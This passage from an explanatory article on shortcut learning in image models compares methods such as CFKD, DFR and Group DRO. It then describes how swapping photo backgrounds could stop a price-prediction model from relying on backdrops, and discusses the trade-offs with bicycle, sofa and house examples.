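CFKD came first in six of the nine versions, but the comparison favours it in some ways. Its teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data, which the other methods never received. DFR had to reuse training images, most of which the network had already memorised, so there was little error left to learn from. DFR did much better on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group. Delzer and Bender also applied Group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, instead of from the start. Bender also helped develop CFKD, so the study isn't fully independent.

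Even so, the result fits the Waterbirds comparison. CFKD and background swapping both add new images that contradict the shortcut, while DFR and Group DRO use only the few that already exist.

Scarce data also made it hard to choose the best version of a model, because most validation sets had only two images from each minority group. A model that gets half the images in such a group right has a 25% chance of getting both validation images right. If a developer tries 20 such models and their errors are independent, at least one will almost certainly get a perfect score by luck. For backgrounds, the developer could avoid this by making a larger validation set from held-out items pasted onto mismatched backgrounds.

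### Swapping backgrounds for a price model

None of these four studies predicts prices, but background swapping needs only a few changes:

1. Sort the training items into price bands. Cut out each item, fill in the background and label the background with the price band of its original item.
2. For each training example, choose a price band at random, with all bands equally likely. Paste the item onto a background from that band, and keep the item's own price as the target.
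3. Train a second model in the same way, but always choose the background from the item's own price band.
4. Test the original model and both new ones on items and backgrounds from sellers who aren't in the training data. Compare their errors on ordinary photos, their errors on mismatched photos, and their swap ratios between backgrounds from the top and bottom bands.

The model in the third step is a control, because pasting and resizing could change the predictions even if the backgrounds still matched the prices. Both new models train on pasted photos, so a difference between their swap ratios would mostly come from breaking the link between background and price.

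Choosing the bands equally often ensures that backgrounds from rare, expensive items appear regularly, though this may not matter much. On Waterbirds without minority groups, drawing backgrounds from the whole collection gave a worst-group accuracy of 91.7%, compared with 92.2% for drawing evenly by class. The most important requirement is that the choice of background doesn't depend on the item's price.

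Swapping backgrounds won't remove cues on the item itself, such as traces the camera leaves in its pixels. Randomly resizing the item could also hide a legitimate cue, such as the size of a child's bike compared with its surroundings.

A company that can't retrain its model would need other measures, such as telling the model to ignore the background or editing the photos to look more alike.

### What the background was worth

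If the background helps to predict prices, training on swapped backgrounds makes the model less accurate until the market changes. In the hypothetical market, it would produce the appearance-only model, whose error stays at $40, while the combined model's error rises from $27 to $54 after every seller switches to a white background.

The better choice depends on how many sellers are likely to change their photos. If the same share of $100 and $200 sellers switch from other backgrounds to white, the model trained on swapped backgrounds is the more accurate one once that share passes about 38%. A developer who expects fewer sellers to switch, and who cares only about average error, would do better to keep using the background. But a developer who wants two sellers of the same item to get the same suggested price might accept the extra error.

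Bicycle photos are good candidates for background swapping because the background isn't part of the sale. The main difficulty is that the original backdrop shows between the spokes, so a mask made of large patches would carry some of it into the new photo. With solid backgrounds like those in *AI Blue Book*, the developer could recolour the backdrop instead.

For many second-hand goods, it is less clear whether to train on swapped backgrounds. A cat in the background of a sofa photo may be a good reason to lower the price, and swapping backgrounds would teach the model to ignore the cat.

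Buyers pay for a house's street as well as the house, and swapping the whole background would remove the link between street and price from the training data. Suppose identical houses sell for £400,000 on a quiet street and £300,000 beside a main road. If the developer pastes each house onto both streets equally often and keeps its original price, the training photos will show identical houses on the quiet street at both prices. A model trained to minimise squared error will then predict £350,000 on either street and be £50,000 off every time. Its swap ratio will be 1, but the correct ratio between these streets is 1.33.

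The developer could instead keep the street unchanged and swap only the parts that shouldn't affect the price. In the Cambridge photos, the developer might replace each parked car with one from a randomly chosen photo, but keep the trees and neighbouring houses in place.
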